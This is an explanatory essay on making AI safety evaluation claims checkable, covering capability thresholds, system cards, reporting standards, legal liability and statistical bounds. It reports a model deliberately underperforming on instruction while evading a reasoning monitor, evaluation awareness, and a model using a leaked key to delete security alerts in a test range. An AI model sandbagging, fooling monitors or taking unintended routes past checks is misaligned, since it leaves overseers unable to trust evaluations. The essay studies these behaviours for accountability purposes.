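# Testing claims about AI safety evaluations: what makes them verifiable, falsifiable and open to challenge in court

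## What safety evaluation claims say, and three ways of testing them

A safety claim is a published statement about an AI model's dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its overall risk, or the testing behind any of these. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, make such claims when they release a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes a typical claim, that the model "does not reach our High threshold" in AI self-improvement. Regulators, customers and investors may rely on such claims, but few of them could repeat the tests behind them. Whether anyone could show a claim to be false depends partly on its wording and the evidence, and partly on the law.

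### From a test to a decision

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help a person do, something seriously harmful, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a protected computer network. Testers cannot let a model help build a weapon to see whether it succeeds, so they measure related skills instead. One of OpenAI's tests of Astra used 108 questions about published laboratory protocols. Each question introduces a serious error into a protocol, describes the failed result, and asks how to fix the procedure. Nineteen scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience provided the human baseline. Astra scored 41.36%, below OpenAI's warning threshold of 54%, which was the 80th-percentile expert score.

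Such a score has consequences only if a rule specifies them. Developers set out these rules in a safety framework, a published document on thresholds, tests and safeguards. A threshold is the level of capability at which the developer's own rules call for stronger safeguards or a halt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the resulting promises as "if-then commitments", meaning that if a model reaches the threshold, the developer will take the promised action. Companies name their thresholds differently. Google DeepMind (2025) has Critical Capability Levels and added Tracked Capability Levels in April 2026, while OpenAI uses "High" and "Critical".

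OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it can meaningfully help novices create known threats. It reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole engineering cycle of a biological threat without human intervention. OpenAI may release a High model only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified them.

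To decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI staff run automated tests, each with a warning level fixed in advance, and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The panel can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for deeper study, for instance by outside experts. It does not have to follow the test scores, since OpenAI describes the determination as a "holistic judgment" on all the available evidence. Senior management then accepts or rejects the panel's recommendation, overseen by a board committee.

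Astra's biology results show how much room that leaves for judgment. OpenAI ran four tests for the High threshold and counted three as above the warning level. On a set of virology questions, Astra scored 55.78% against a warning level of 31%. On a test of hands-on laboratory know-how, it scored 63.33% against a warning level of 80%, but OpenAI then counted every refusal to answer as a correct answer, which raised the score to 90%. The adjustment makes sense because a model trained to refuse dangerous questions may know more than its answers show, but without it the score would have been below the warning level. OpenAI concluded that it should treat Astra as High.

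Refusals are one reason a test may miss a model's abilities. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, training and effort that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. Better elicitation may uncover abilities that an earlier test missed, so OpenAI calls its results a lower bound. A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. OpenAI examined a related ability by instructing Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor reading the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of them for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra was following instructions, the experiment is not evidence that it underperforms of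 its own accord, but OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch such behaviour reliably.

Developers often respond to this uncertainty by assuming the worse case. In February, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) treated the model as High in cybersecurity while saying that the company had no definitive evidence that it was. In August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and it paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls. By Astra's release on 3 September, OpenAI had determined that the model did reach Critical. A later finding that a model was weaker than feared could show that "This model reaches Critical" was false, but not "We treat this model as High", which only reports the developer's decision.

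### Where the results appear

Most results appear in a system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is more than 190 pages long. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, which cover all its models together and appear on a separate schedule, so the reasoning behind a sentence in a system card may be in another document. OpenAI likewise keeps a second framework for legal purposes, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets European rules and SB 53, California's statute on frontier AI.

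The public record is incomplete, and it changes. OpenAI reserves the right to redact or summarise its disclosures to protect intellectual property or safety. It amended the Astra system card on three dates in the month of release, once to correct scores on HealthBench, a health evaluation it had run with the wrong configuration. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that the company was also rewriting the framework, which defines High and Critical. A phrase such as "our High threshold" therefore has a fixed meaning only when it is tied to a dated version of the framework.

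*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) compares eight release documents from four companies. The better ones let an outsider follow the reasoning from a measured capability, through the threshold and safeguards, to the decision to release. The weaker ones state a conclusion without the rule used to reach it. The comparison is one researcher's close reading, without scoring, but it describes the practical problem well.

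### Five kinds of claim

The simplest kind of safety claim is a *test result*, a statement of what happened when testers ran a particular model on a particular task. An example is Astra's score of 41.36% on the protocol questions.

A *threshold claim* places a model above or below a line in a safety framework. Anthropic stated in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 "does not cross the CB-2 threshold". A model has CB-2 capabilities if it can replace the rare specialists even a well-funded team would need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. No single test measures that capability. Anthropic relied in part on evidence that another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, was stronger in this area and had not crossed the threshold either.

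A *safeguard claim* concerns the protections around a model. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that it had not found evidence of a "critical-severity jailbreak". A jailbreak is a prompt or technique that gets past a model's safeguards. Taken literally, the claim describes the results of a search, and it would still be true if a serious jailbreak existed that Anthropic had not found.

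A *process claim* is a developer's claim that it followed its own rules. Anthropic wrote in the same document that it had tested the model's level of risk in several areas "as outlined in our RSP", referring to its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Whether such a claim is true doesn't establish whether the model is dangerous.

The broadest kind of claim is an *overall risk judgment*. Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Claude Opus 5, the risk of catastrophic harm from a model acting against its developers' intentions, as "very low". About five weeks later, it changed the rating to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic attributed the change to its increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

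Broader safety claims tend to come with less public evidence. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) distinguish descriptive claims, which give a score, from normative ones, which assert that a model is safe enough or that its safeguards are adequate. They argue that the claims with the greatest consequences are often the hardest to reproduce, and call this an "evidential inversion". For example, when a company reports that outside experts found a model gave no dangerous help above a threshold, it almost never publishes the test protocol or the reasons for the threshold. Their position paper aims to persuade a leading machine-learning conference to change its rules, and its reproducibility grades are their own judgments, but the secrecy it describes is easy to confirm from the companies' system cards.

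### Falsifiable, verifiable and legally testable

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in the 1930s that a scientific theory must rule out some possible observations. The claim that all swans are white does this, because a single black swan would refute it, even though no number of white swans can prove it. A theory that fits every possible observation carries no information about the world.

A claim is *falsifiable* if it rules out some possible observation, which would show the claim to be false. The claim that Astra scored 41.36% rules out every other score on the same test under the same conditions. The claim that Astra does not reach High in self-improvement rules out less than it seems to, because people could disagree at length about whether a model had reached that level. OpenAI defines it as an impact equal to giving each of its researchers a "highly performant mid-career research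 engineer assistant", compared with 2024. The claim also concerns the most a model can do, so it isn't established by a test that yields a lower bound, which shows only that the model can do at least that much. A rating of "very low" risk rules out hardly anything, because a catastrophe could happen even if it had been improbable.

A claim is *verifiable* if someone other than the speaker can check it with evidence they can obtain. Many falsifiable claims are not verifiable. Astra, for example, scored 63.33% on a test of laboratory know-how, whose 60 questions OpenAI wrote with a partner, Gryphon Scientific, and has never published. Running the test again would show whether the score is wrong, but outsiders don't have the questions. Secrecy protects the test as well as the company, because a model may recall the answers if published questions end up in its training data. Even relatively open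 releases leave some claims unverifiable. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026. Independent evaluations of it exist alongside Anthropic's own reports, but key parts of the risk report remain redacted, and third parties still cannot reproduce the results on which the safety claims rest.

A claim is *legally testable* if it is definite enough for a court or regulator to find it true or false under a law that applies to it. Vague praise, which lawyers call puffery, is not definite enough. A claim that anyone could check may still not be legally testable, because no law applies to it. Suppose a university group gives away a model and reports that it refuses 94% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench, a public test set. Anyone can download the model and the prompts and repeat the test, and the true figure may turn out to be 70%. But if the group did not use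 the number to sell anything, raise investment or obtain government money, it is hard to name a law under which anyone could sue.

Conversely, a court may settle a claim that no outsider could have checked beforehand, because a plaintiff whose lawsuit survives its first stage can demand internal documents and question employees under oath.

### Who can challenge a statement in the United States

Proving that a statement was false is rarely enough to win a case. American law often also requires particularity, knowledge and materiality, in different strengths and combinations. Particularity means specifying which statement was false, who made it, when and where they made it, and why it was false. Knowledge, or scienter, is the speaker's state of mind, which can range from intent through recklessness to good-faith error. A misstatement is material if it would have mattered to the people the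 law protects. For example, OpenAI's first HealthBench scores for Astra were wrong, but the cause was a faulty configuration that the company corrected within three weeks, which looks like a good-faith error. An accuser would still have to explain to whom the difference mattered.

American law has no general rule against false statements about AI safety, so each challenger needs a statute that covers their relationship to the company.

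| Challenger | Main law | Link to the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | Securities Exchange Act of 1934, section 10(b), with Rule 10b-5; Securities Act of 1933 | They bought or sold the company's securities |
| Consumers | State consumer-protection laws, such as California's Unfair Competition Law | They usually must have bought something and lost money |
| Competitors | Lanham Act, section 43(a) | False advertising harmed their sales or reputation |
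| Federal Trade Commission | Federal Trade Commission Act, section 5 | The statement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers |
| State attorneys general | State laws against deceptive practices; in California also SB 53 | The company did business in the state or falls under its AI statute |
| Whistleblowers | False Claims Act | The falsehood bore on a claim for federal money; they sue in the government's name and share what it recovers |

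Investors' position is changing fastest. Business Standard's *Anthropic unveils Claude Fable 5, limits access to advanced Mythos model* reported in June 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed confidentially for public listings, and Anthropic's *Announcements* page records the start of the company's investor roadshow on 10 November. Rule 10b-5 already applies to private sales of shares, but private plaintiffs suing under it must prove scienter. In a public offering, section 11 of the Securities Act also lets buyers sue the company over a material falsehood in its registration statement without proving that anyone there knew of it.

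## Rewriting a safety statement so that it can be checked

Suppose a developer publishes the claim "Model M does not pose a serious cyber risk". No test result would clearly contradict it. If the model broke into a simulated company network, the developer could reply that the network was too simple for the risk to count as serious, or that the released product's safeguards would have stopped a real attacker. A checkable version prevents such replies by specifying in advance the model version and its safeguards, the capability, the threshold, the test set, the elicitation, the scoring rule, the number of attempts, the decision rule, and the date and deployment covered.

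### From a reassurance to a proposition

The same model can be released in several configurations. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card covers one model in two configurations. Fable 5 has additional safeguards that block high-risk tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5, available only to a few trusted partners, has the relevant safeguards lifted. A statement about "the model" could therefore be true of Fable 5 and false of Mythos 5. The mode of use may also matter. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), for example, covers a model with two modes, one of them single-agent. For Model M, the useful test is with the safeguards off. With them on, a failed attack may show only that the model refused, and an attacker who gets past them would have the model's full abilities. The sentence becomes "With its safeguards off, version 1.0 of Model M does not pose a serious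 cyber risk."

"Cyber risk" still covers everything from writing fraudulent emails to shutting down a power grid. In its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI narrowed this range by studying past incidents that caused severe harm. Each required three skills: finding advanced flaws to exploit, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. Model M's developer means the automated attack, so the sentence becomes "With its safeguards off, version 1.0 of Model M cannot attack a computer network on its own," which a single successful attack would refute.

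The developer doesn't want to promise so much, since even a weak model may succeed once by luck. It needs a measurable threshold, and a phrase such as "expert level" isn't one. OpenAI gives two expert scores for the 108 biology protocol questions it uses, a median of 42% and a "consensus" score of 54%, so a model that scored 48% would beat one and miss the other. Model M's developer picks a number: "With its safeguards off, Model M completes fewer than 10% of a fixed set of network-attack exercises."

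The set has to stay fixed because new exercises change the score. OpenAI reported results for GPT-5.3-Codex on 15 scenarios in its Cyber Range, an emulated network in which the model must plan and carry out an attack. Four of the scenarios were new. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 80% of the 15, and the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed 60%. On the eleven older scenarios alone, they passed 91% and 82%. If the threshold had been 75%, adding the four scenarios would have moved the earlier model from above it to below it, with no change in the model. Missing results can have a similar effect. The 47% reported for GPT-5.2 Thinking equals seven passes out of 15, although the table has no result for that model on the four new scenarios. Its pass rate on the eleven with a result is 64%.

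Elicitation can also reverse a comparison. Irregular, a security company that tested GPT-5.3-Codex for OpenAI, allowed it up to 1,000 turns per challenge, gave it web search, and made it continue when it gave up early. The model averaged 86% on simulated network attacks, while the older GPT-5.2 Thinking averaged 100%. But Irregular ran the older model in different software, so the gap may come from the set-up. Weak elicitation also makes it easy to get a reassuring result. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, a blog post on that model's system card, raised this objection to experiments that failed partly because the model sat idle for hours. He thinks the relevant measure is what a smart user can get out of the model, and such a user would have stepped in. Adding the tools to the claim about Model M gives its final wording: "with safeguards off and stated tools, Model M completes fewer than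 10% of a fixed set of network-attack exercises".

The remaining items belong in a record beside the sentence. For example, the scoring rule has to specify whether success by an unintended route counts. In a Cyber Range scenario on evading detection software, GPT-5.3-Codex set off too many alerts, found a key in a log, used it to delete the alerts, and then retrieved the hidden target. OpenAI treated the exposed key as a flaw in the exercise and removed it. The model then failed, which is the result in the published table. That is a reasonable way to score the intended skill, but a real attacker would have used the key.

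The number of attempts can change a score even more. On the Cyber Range, a pass means at least one success in 16 trials. A model that succeeds in 10% of single attempts would pass such a scenario about 81% of the time, since 1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.81. On CVE-Bench, a public set of flaws in web applications, OpenAI instead measured success in single attempts, over three runs, to see how consistent the model was. Either rule can be right, because an attacker who can retry unnoticed needs only one success, while one who must stay hidden needs to succeed reliably, but a score means little unless the rule is reported with it. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, another of Irregular's tests, but does not say how many attempts the model made, so a reader cannot tell how strong this evidence is. Model M's zero comes from ten attempts, which are too few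 to establish that its success rate is below 10%.

A decision rule links each possible result to a conclusion, and it constrains the developer only if it existed before the results. The date matters because wording changes. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic corrected the Claude Opus 4.6 system card's description of an earlier commitment, replacing "all future models" above a certain capability with "all future frontier models" to match the original promise. Anyone who quoted the 6 February version would have attributed a broader promise to the company than it had made.

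| Item | Model M's record |
|---|---|
| Version and safeguards | Version 1.0, safeguards off |
| Capability | Breaking into a network and reaching a target inside it without human help |
| Threshold | Success on 10% of the exercises, with one attempt at each |
| Test set | 100 simulated networks, on a list that no one may alter |
| Elicitation | A Linux machine with standard attack tools, no internet access, at most 500 steps |
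| Scoring rule | Success means retrieving a hidden file by any route inside the simulation |
| Attempts | One attempt at each of ten randomly chosen exercises: 0 successes |
| Decision rule | Any success in the ten blocks publication of the claim; written before the test |
| Date and deployment | Tests of 1 September 2026; covers the online service only |

The new claim is much narrower than the original. Model M could satisfy it and still help a criminal find flaws in banking software. A success rate of 15% would refute the new claim, but it would refute "does not pose a serious cyber risk" only if the developer had accepted 10% as the threshold for serious risk. A critic should therefore use definitions and tests from the developer's own documents where they exist, and label any others as assumptions.

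### What real wording commits a developer to

OpenAI wrote that it did not have "definitive evidence" that GPT-5.3-Codex had High capability in cybersecurity, but that it "cannot rule out the possibility". Both statements describe OpenAI's evidence, so they could be true whether or not the model reached High. Refuting the first would require an internal result that established High capability, and refuting the second would require internal evidence that excluded it. An outsider who showed that the model was dangerous, or harmless, would refute neither, since OpenAI might not have had that evidence when it made the statements in February.

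OpenAI did attach a rule to its "cannot rule out" conclusion. Its stated reason was that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass its "canary thresholds", or early-warning levels, on all three of its cybersecurity tests, so a failure on any one of them would have undercut that reason. But the text of the system card gives no values for the thresholds, and readers can't work them out from the scores. The previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, matched GPT-5.3-Codex on a set of hacking puzzles but scored lower on CVE-Bench (87% against 90%) and the Cyber Range (53% against 80%). OpenAI attributes the older model's shortfall to operational consistency, which it measures with CVE-Bench, but a reader cannot tell whether the gap of three percentage points on that test separated a pass from a fail.

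OpenAI makes a bolder claim about AI self-improvement in the same document, where it writes that the results indicate "we can rule out High". This is a claim about the model itself, and it would be false if GPT-5.3-Codex could match a performant mid-career research engineer. The evidence is two tests on private material, one of which uses 20 problems that each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. The model did about as well as its predecessor on one test and slightly worse on the other. These results support the claim that the model is no better than its predecessor, but OpenAI's text gives no score that would have prevented it from ruling out High.

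According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an analysis in an archive of companies' published terms, Google disclosed that the model had reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the Critical Capability Level. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* defines such a level as the minimal set of capabilities that a model needs to cause severe harm by a particular path. "Not reached" is therefore a claim about the model, and demonstrating the full set would refute it, but passing the alert threshold would not. A reader may have to combine several documents to restate a Google claim. For Gemini 3 Pro, Samadi worked from a model card and a separate framework report, and took the vocabulary from the framework itself.

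Claims of low risk are hard to test when they give no probability. In a report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own, Anthropic described the overall risk from Claude Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". Comparisons are easier to test. Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 5 poses "very low alignment risk, though higher than for previous Sonnet models". The second half of that statement would be false if the company's own assessment had ranked an earlier Sonnet model as riskier.

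Some of Anthropic's "very low" ratings depend on a comparison with a model it had already rated. Anthropic reasoned that Claude Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had already rated very low, and that it showed no new concerning alignment properties. An outsider could challenge that reasoning by showing that Opus 5 was better than Fable 5 at a dangerous task. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* criticises a similar use of Claude Mythos Preview's risk profile for Opus 4.8, and argues that the reassurance in places "outruns the evidence". It does not claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe, but its criticism points to a weakness that rewriting exposes. If the verdict on the older model was wrong, the verdict on the newer one loses its support.

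An older example, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), adds "we believe" to a rating of "low risk" for malicious use and loss of control. Read literally, the statement is false if xAI did not believe it, which again only internal records could show. In the same document, xAI credits its protections with removing "a majority of the risk". To check that claim, a reader would need to know what is being counted, such as harmful requests or expected deaths, because the two counts could give opposite answers.

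### The STREAM standard

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) turned many of these requirements into a reporting standard after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. STREAM stands for Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports. Its first version has 28 criteria in six categories and covers chemistry and biology benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks.

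| Category | Criteria | What the developer must report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat and capability each test concerns; which scores would show the capability to be present or absent; a sample question and answer |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number and format of the questions; who wrote the answer key; how human or automated graders worked and how far they agreed |
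| Model elicitation | 3 | The version tested; the safeguards active; the prompts, tools and computing limits |
| Model performance | 3 | Average or best scores; the uncertainty and number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Who the human comparison group were, how they scored and under what conditions; or why there was no such group and what replaces it |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion and its evidence; what would have overturned it; expected improvements; the time allowed for review; disagreements |

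A grader awards each criterion 1 point, 0.5 or 0. A report earns half a point if it includes everything on a minimum list, and a full point if it also includes all or most of a longer list. The grader scores each test separately on every criterion except those on interpretation, which apply to the report as a whole. Information that the developer published elsewhere does not count. A report loses no points for leaving out secret details if an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, has received them and vouches for them in the report. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report inadequate for independent scrutiny unless it fully satisfies every criterion. The criteria cover only the reporting, so a developer could earn full marks by honestly describing a badly designed test or a dangerous model.

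Two of the criteria require the developer to state which scores count as evidence for or against a capability, and whether it chose those scores before running the test. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of an easy multiple-choice test on which human novices score 60%. A model that scores below 60% very probably lacks expert-level laboratory skills, but a score above 60% is only minor evidence that it has them, so more testing is needed.

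The developer must also state what evidence would have changed its overall conclusion. For full credit, it must report whether it had registered this in advance, publicly or with a credible third party. In the worked example, a model moves to a higher risk level if it meets at least three of five conditions:

1. It scores above the average human expert on two or more benchmarks.
2. It raises novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points.
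3. Testers get past its safeguards in at least 40% of attempts.
4. Internal testers find a "major" increase in threat in at least four scenarios.
5. More than half of an expert panel judge that it needs stronger protections.

Even in an honest company, staff who see a worrying score shortly before a release have a reason to decide that the test was never very important. Registration guards against this. Model M's developer could send its rule and its list of exercises to an outside institute before the first attempt, which would also prove that it had not replaced the exercises afterwards.

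Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report for at least one test, and 16 were at least partly met. No report met the other seven, even partly. These included sample questions, full details of elicitation and concrete conditions that would have falsified the conclusion. Individual reports met fewer criteria. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. By the same measure, the Opus 4 report met no more than 11 of 23 for any test, and the Gemini report no more than 5 of 19.

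They also found a case in which the answer format hid an improvement. OpenAI had tested o3 and its predecessor o1 on virology questions with one correct option each, and both scored 59%. When the test's creators later required the models to pick every correct option, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

The grading involved judgment. Two analysts independently assessed most of the tests, the three authors settled disagreements together, and the companies had a chance to object. All three authors had helped to write STREAM. The scores are weak evidence about the system cards of 2026, because the reports date from spring 2025, before the standard existed, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed.

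### Where rewriting fails

Some words have no measurable equivalent that the developer has accepted. OpenAI's High level in biology depends on whether a model can "meaningfully" help novices. A critic could substitute the 30 percentage points from the STREAM example, but OpenAI could fairly answer that it never adopted that figure. Claims about safeguards have the same problem. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report published by the research institute GovAI, says there is "no agreed way to judge" whether safeguards are effective. In cybersecurity, OpenAI defines High partly by attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", but acknowledges that its Cyber Range does not yet include a hardened target, so even a perfect score there would not show whether the model meets the definition.

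A developer who chooses the rule for judging a claim after seeing the results can make almost any claim come out true. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview examined whether AI progress had sped up, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of models' performance. *Overview*, a summary by hugobowne, reports that the estimated acceleration ranged from 1.86 to 4.3 times, depending on the date chosen as the turning point. If a developer had promised to act once the pace of progress doubled, the choice of date alone could decide whether the promise applied. When no one has fixed the date beforehand, it is honest to report the whole range, as Anthropic did.

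Small connecting words can also give a claim two meanings. Suppose Model M's developer promises extra protections for "models with advanced cyber capability and long-range autonomy", where autonomy means pursuing a long task unaided. The promise may apply only to models with both features, or it may apply to models with either one, just as a museum discount for "students and pensioners" does not require anyone to be both. If Model M has the cyber capability but not the autonomy, whether the developer broke its promise depends on the reading. The same problem arose in the 2026 dispute over safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. Writing "both" or "either" fixes this, but even "either" fails if the list is open-ended. For example, OpenAI introduces the two routes to High in cybersecurity with the word "including", so evidence that a model can take neither route does not strictly prove that it is below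 High.

### The case for judgment

Developers have good reason not to rely on a score alone, because a fixed score can mismeasure the real risk. The hacking puzzles that OpenAI uses test isolated skills along scripted paths, and CVE-Bench covers only web applications. The Cyber Range has no active defenders and less clutter than a real network, which makes attacks easier. OpenAI therefore treats excellent scores on all three tests as necessary for High but not sufficient. The virology results for o3 show that a score can also err in the opposite direction, because a threshold based on the easier format would have shown no progress. Google DeepMind likewise combines its early-warning tests with a "holistic" assessment and an explicit decision about whether the risk is acceptable.

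This argument counts strongly against binding a developer to a single number, but it only weakly supports keeping the rule private or waiting to write it until the results are in. Reed and colleagues accept that holistic decisions are harder to register in advance, and ask only for an indicative set of results that would signal a higher risk than expected. McCaslin and colleagues allow developers to change their interpretation later if they acknowledge the change. The rule can even include judgment, as with the expert panel in their list of five conditions.

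When OpenAI counted GPT-6 Astra's refusals as correct answers in September, it was following a practice it had described in February, in the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex. A reader can therefore confirm that the rule came before the result. Without the earlier description, the decision could have looked like an adjustment made to reach a preferred conclusion. Model M's developer could also publish its rule in advance and still keep its discretion. It could reserve the right to rate the risk higher than the ten attempts suggest, and promise to publish its reasons whenever it rates the risk lower than the rule requires.

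## Which results would show the claim to be false

Model M's developer claims that, with safeguards off and stated tools, the model completes fewer than 10% of a fixed set of network-attack exercises. Its evidence is ten failed attempts. The claim is false if the true success rate is 10% or more. At exactly 10%, each attempt fails with probability 0.9, so a model that just misses the standard would still fail all ten attempts about a third of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

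More attempts make passing by luck less likely. Scientists commonly accept a 5% chance of this kind of error. The chance is 5.2% with 28 attempts and 4.7% with 29, so the developer needed at least 29 failed attempts in a row to meet that standard.

### How much zero successes can show

A reader who sees zero successes in n attempts may also want to know how high the true rate could be. If the rate is p, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

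(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If n independent trials produce zero successes, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is the value of p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Any higher rate would have produced zero successes less than 5% of the time. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is close to −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, −np ≈ −3, or p ≈ 3/n.

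| Attempts, all failures | Chance of this if the true rate is 10% | Exact upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 26% | 30% |
| 29 | 4.7% | 9.8% | 10.3% |
| 40 | 1.5% | 7.2% | 7.5% |
| 100 | below 0.01% | 3.0% | 3.0% |

Model M's ten failures are thus compatible with a true rate of up to 26%, well over twice the threshold.

The formula comes from medicine, where a small trial may find no harmful side effects because it treated few patients. Carter and Woolson (2004) derive the exact bound for such trials in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*. Drug-safety specialists use the approximation, which they call the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes it as a regulatory requirement. The bound assumes that investigators would have noticed any harm that occurred. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* therefore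 advises readers to ask how thorough the search was, as well as how many patients took part.

The most common error bar in AI research is based on the standard error, √(r(1 − r)/n), where r is the observed success rate and n is the number of attempts. When r is zero, so is the standard error, so Model M's result would appear as 0% with no uncertainty. The method also fails less visibly. In simulations with 100 questions, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*) found that its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives they recommend, gives an upper limit of about 28% for ten failures in ten attempts, close to the exact bound.

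Claims about rare harms need far larger tests than claims about common ones. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how many prompts a developer must try without getting a harmful answer to keep the chance of a false pass below 5%. The number is 299 if the harm occurs once in 100 prompts, about 3,000 if it occurs once in 1,000, and about 30,000 if it occurs once in 10,000. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 items. A clean result on AdvBench, a well-known set of 520 harmful prompts, puts the rate below about one in 174 with 95% confidence. This bound is useful for a common harm but provides little evidence about one that would be catastrophic at one in 10,000. Kaur's harm rates are assumptions rather than measurements, but the mathematics is elementary and any developer could publish the bound at no cost.

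### Why related attempts count for less

These calculations treat each attempt as independent evidence. Suppose the developer had run 40 attempts on only eight networks, using five nearly identical copies of each. If the model always solves either all five copies of a network or none of them, the 40 attempts contain no more information than eight would, so the upper bound rises from 7.2% to 31%.

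Real tasks are usually less closely related than that. The standard correction, which Kaur applies to AI tests, divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Here m is the number of attempts in each related group, and ρ is the correlation between their results, from 0 for unrelated attempts to 1 for identical ones. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, 40 attempts count as about 13 independent ones.

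Treating related questions as independent can greatly understate the standard error, even in a large test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined a reading-comprehension test in which many questions concern the same passage. Counting the 9,622 questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.44 points, and allowing for the shared passages raised it to 1.34. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent questions, the test was about as informative as one with a thousand unrelated questions.

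Counting each step of a long attempt as a separate trial can also inflate the count. If an expert sends a model a hundred prompts, each based on the previous answer, Kaur counts this as one trial. For the same reason, Model M's ten attempts remain ten trials, although each allowed up to 500 steps. Kaur also found a published result that mixes two ways of counting. The model card for Anthropic's Claude 2 reported harmful responses in four cases out of 328 prompts, but the testers had collected five responses to each prompt. A reader can estimate how many prompts lead to harmful responses, but not the share of responses that are harmful, which is closer to what users would experience.

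The fixed list of 100 exercises makes a small difference in the other direction. If Model M can always solve exactly ten of them and never the other 90, a random draw of ten different exercises misses all the solvable ones 33% of the time, instead of 35%. Running the whole list would remove the chance involved in selecting exercises, but the total might still vary between runs because a model's output is partly random.

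### The unpublished run

A week after the first test, and before publishing the claim, the developer's staff test Model M again on 20 exercises drawn at random from the same list. They keep the same tools and 500-step limit, but they write a better prompt and tell the model to continue whenever it gives up early. It succeeds four times, and the developer does not publish the result.

Four successes in 20 is a rate of 20%, twice the threshold. But a model with a true rate of 10% would average two successes in 20 attempts, and would sometimes do better. The probability of at least four is one minus the probabilities of zero, one, two and three:

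1 − (0.122 + 0.270 + 0.285 + 0.190) ≈ 0.13

If the true rate were 10%, a result at least this bad would occur about 13% of the time. By the 5% standard, the run casts doubt on the claim but doesn't refute it. Five successes in the same number of attempts would have been enough to refute it, because the probability of a result at least that bad is 4.3%. Eight successes in 40 attempts would also have been enough, because the success rate observed in this run is stronger evidence when it comes from more attempts.

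The 13% is the chance of four or more successes if the true rate is 10%, not the probability that the claim is true. The claim requires a rate below 10%, and lower rates make such a result less likely, so 13% is the most favourable figure the developer could cite. At a true rate of 5%, the chance falls to 1.6%. Exactly four successes are about 2.4 times as likely at a true rate of 20% as at 10%.

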